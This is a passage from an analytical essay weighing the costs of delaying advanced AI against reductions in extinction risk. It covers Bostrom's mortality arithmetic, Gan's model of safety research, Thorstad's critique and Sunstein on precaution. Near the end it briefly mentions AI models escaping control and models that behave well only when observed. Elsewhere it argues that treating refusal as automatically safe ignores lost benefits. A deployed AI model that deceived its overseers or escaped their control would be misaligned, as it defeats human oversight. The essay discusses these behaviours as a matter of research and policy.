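A simpler calculation makes the important assumptions easier to see. By Bostrom's figure, about 170,000 people die every day, which is roughly 60 million a year, or 0.7% of the 8.2 billion people alive. If advanced AI would immediately end all these deaths, delaying it by a year would mean that 0.7% of the people now living die. If only people now living count, the delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

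Few people expect AI to end every death overnight. If it prevented a tenth of deaths, the delay would have to remove only 0.07 points. Counting future generations lowers the figure much further. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimates that at least 100 trillion more people can be expected to live, even if humanity never leaves Earth.

| What AI would do | Who counts | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay |
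|---|---|---|
| End all deaths | People now alive | 0.7 points |
| End a tenth of deaths | People now alive | 0.07 points |
| End all deaths | People now alive, with all future people together counting as much | 0.4 points |
| End all deaths | 100 trillion future people, each counting 1% as much as a living person | 0.006 points |
| End all deaths | 100 trillion future people, each counting fully | 0.00006 points |

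The first and last rows differ by a factor of more than 10,000, so two people could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about a pause.

The example also shows a weakness in Bostrom's timing models. They assume that 2.5% of people die each year without superintelligence. This gives the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years, but it implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. With a rate of 1%, which leaves some room for the aging of people now alive, his basic formula gives a wait of more than eight years instead of eight months.

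### How much risk a safeguard removes

Some restrictions slow AI down without making anyone safer. Two restrictions might each delay the end of all deaths by a month, during which about 5 million people would die. If the first cuts the risk of extinction by half a percentage point, it saves, on average, 41 million of the people now alive. If the second cuts the risk by 0.01 percentage points, it saves 820,000. Extinction would be equally terrible in both cases, but for people now alive only the first restriction is worth having.

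Counting 100 trillion future people would justify the second restriction as well, since lowering extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points would then save 10 billion lives on average. It still wouldn't justify a filter on rude jokes, which doesn't reduce extinction risk. Counting so many people also magnifies mistakes, because a restriction that accidentally raised the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point would lose a billion lives on average.

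Restrictions could quite plausibly backfire. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could do so. It could push the work to less careful developers or into secret military programs. It could also let computing power build up, making progress more explosive when the pause ends. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse a later one. Someone who cares greatly about preventing extinction therefore has more reason than anyone to check that a restriction works. They should also ask whether the same staff and political goodwill could achieve more elsewhere.

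A pause helps only if safety research makes progress. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M, asks how much progress is needed. He models a developer that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes development at the original pace. The developer must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe near 1% without falling more than a year behind schedule.

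In his scenario, the strongest model starts out about 57 times too dangerous, so research has to halve the risk nearly six times. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes about three months. If research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no plan can keep both promises. If research is just productive enough for this particular plan, the plan lowers the total risk from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

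If the model is right, the delay of up to a year does far more good than harm. In the earlier example, it does at most about 0.7 points of harm and removes 67 points of risk. But Gan fitted the model to the AI Futures Project's judgments, including the 75% mentioned earlier, and he notes that nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

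If 100 trillion lives are at stake, a one-in-a-billion cut in extinction risk is worth 100,000 lives. This reasoning could justify almost any restriction, because it is hard to prove that a restriction doesn't cut the risk by one in a billion. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, and it can rule out ordinary benefits almost as firmly as safetyism would.

One reply is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff, but this is hard to do consistently. A short car trip has less than a one-in-a-million chance of killing the driver, so someone who ignored every risk that small would never wear a seat belt. Yet wearing one is clearly worthwhile over a lifetime of driving. Similarly, a thousand small safeguards could matter together even if the chance that any one of them prevents harm is below the cutoff.

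Another reply is to cap how much any outcome can be worth, as Jones does for consumption when γ is above 1. The stakes then can't grow without limit, but a cap on the value of lives implies that saving another billion people might eventually count for almost nothing.

It seems better to ask what evidence supports the tiny probability. An engineer can have good evidence that a part fails once in a million uses, but a one-in-a-billion chance that a chatbot filter prevents a catastrophe is usually made up, and the filter could as easily do harm. Critics could also make up a one-in-a-billion chance that a blocked answer would have helped a scientist stop a pandemic that would have killed everyone. Without evidence, neither claim should determine whether the filter is used.

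Defenders of AI safety often reply that their risk estimates aren't tiny, and many put the risk of extinction at 10% or more. That answers the objection for a pause that might remove a large part of the risk, but not for a safeguard that removes a billionth of it.

### Thorstad's doubts about the estimates

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future people count fully, but questions the arithmetic. He starts from Bostrom's 2013 claim that if Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives over a billion years, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives.

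Thorstad replies that this is a far larger achievement than it sounds. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving ten million centuries, humanity would need a risk of only about two in a million per century. Many of the people who make such arguments put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, roughly 100,000 times higher. Nobody alive today can do much about the risk a million years from now.

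He also objects that the estimates ignore background risk. If humanity avoids an AI catastrophe, something else may destroy it soon afterward. If the risk of extinction is a constant 20% per century, humanity can expect to last only about four more centuries after surviving this one. The higher the background risk, the less humanity gains by removing one danger, so pessimism about extinction can weaken the case for preventing an AI catastrophe.

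Thorstad also objects that the estimates assume a large, steady population, when standard projections leave a real chance that it will fall below a billion.

These corrections can greatly change an estimate. Thorstad reworked one by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for a $250 billion program against biological catastrophes. In one version of their model, the program cost between $18 and $50 for each year of life it saved. When he allowed for background risk of 20% per century and assumed that the program helps only in the near future, the cost rose to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best health charities save a year of life for about $100. Governments often pay tens of thousands of dollars to save one, so the program might still be reasonable public policy.

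In the delay example, if the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, humanity can expect to survive about five centuries, including this one. With 10 billion people living 100 years each, extinction now would mean the loss of 50 billion lives instead of 100 trillion. To be worthwhile, a year's delay would have to remove about 0.12 percentage points of risk, which is 2,000 times the figure in the table's last row but still less than the 0.7 points required when counting only people now alive. Thorstad's argument therefore greatly weakens astronomical estimates but has very little effect on the case for a safeguard that removes a whole percentage point.

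Defenders reply that the risk may be high now but soon fall to a very low level and stay there, a possibility Thorstad mostly sets aside in this paper. The future would then be long, and surviving this century would be worth almost as much as Bostrom thought. Nobody has good evidence about the risks of the year 3000, so this reply is a weak basis for a precise estimate.

### Sunstein on precaution

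People who distrust these calculations sometimes turn to the precautionary principle. Its strong form requires regulating a possible danger even without proof that significant harm is likely, and puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects this version because doing nothing also creates risks, so the principle forbids that too and "leads in no direction at all".

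Applied to AI, the principle would forbid releasing a model that might help someone make a pathogen, but also forbid withholding it, because that might delay a vaccine. People who think the principle clearly favors one side have usually noticed only one of the risks. Critics of safetyism make much the same complaint, and Sunstein's argument supports them against anyone who treats a refusal as automatically safe.

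Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, accepts weaker versions of the precautionary principle and calls it sensible to say that a lack of decisive evidence shouldn't rule out regulation. The Rio Declaration, a 1992 international statement on the environment, takes this position where damage might be serious or irreversible, but it requires measures to be cost-effective. A developer following it could restrict a model before anyone had proved the danger but would still have to count the lost benefits.

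In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) gives several reasons to take extra care against worst cases. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and help much later. And sometimes people have no good way to assign probabilities to the possible outcomes.

The point about politicians only partly fits AI, because some dangers may arrive within a few years and companies have already imposed expensive safeguards on themselves. The point about uncertainty fits better, but planning for the worst case leads back to paralysis if doing nothing could also end in extinction. For example, a world without advanced AI might fail to stop an engineered pandemic. Choosing the more cautious course then requires at least a rough estimate of how likely extinction is under each.

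His idea of buying an option is more practical. The monitoring and staged release discussed earlier are options of this kind, and they usually burden users less than a ban does.

### The estimates that could change minds

The parties disagree most visibly about the chance that AI will cause extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a post by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that put it below 1%, while Scott Alexander's guess was 33%. LeCun's figure would justify the gamble in every cell of Jones's table, but Alexander's would not justify it anywhere in the rows where γ is 2 or 3. In those rows, if the chance of extinction is between about 7% and 26%, the answer depends entirely on whether AI would make people live much longer.

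Evidence could change these estimates. METR thought the risk from Anthropic's July models was low mainly because of what the models couldn't do, so a model able to escape control should raise people's estimates unless safeguards have also improved. The estimates should fall if researchers become able to reliably tell an honest model from one that behaves well only when observed.

The harm from waiting depends on how soon AI would lower death rates. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would do so quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then time to reach people. If AI-designed drugs started passing trials and cutting mortality within a few years, delay would look much more harmful. But if doctors found a way to slow aging without superintelligence, people now alive could wait decades for a safer launch.

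Estimates of how much risk a safeguard removes are the least reliable. To improve them, researchers would have to test whether months of safety work make models less likely to deceive people or resist control, and whether the same methods still work on the next, stronger model. It would be hard to justify extending a pause that had produced no such progress after six months, or ending one early if it was halving failures every three months, as in Gan's scenario.

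No experiment can determine how much future generations should count, but some safeguards can be judged without settling that question. A safeguard might, for example, add a year's wait for AI that would end all deaths. Someone who cares only about the living and someone who counts every future person should both accept the wait if the safeguard lowers extinction risk by two percentage points, and both should reject it if the safeguard doesn't lower the risk at all. Their ethical disagreement affects the decision only if the reduction is between 0.00006 and 0.7 percentage points.
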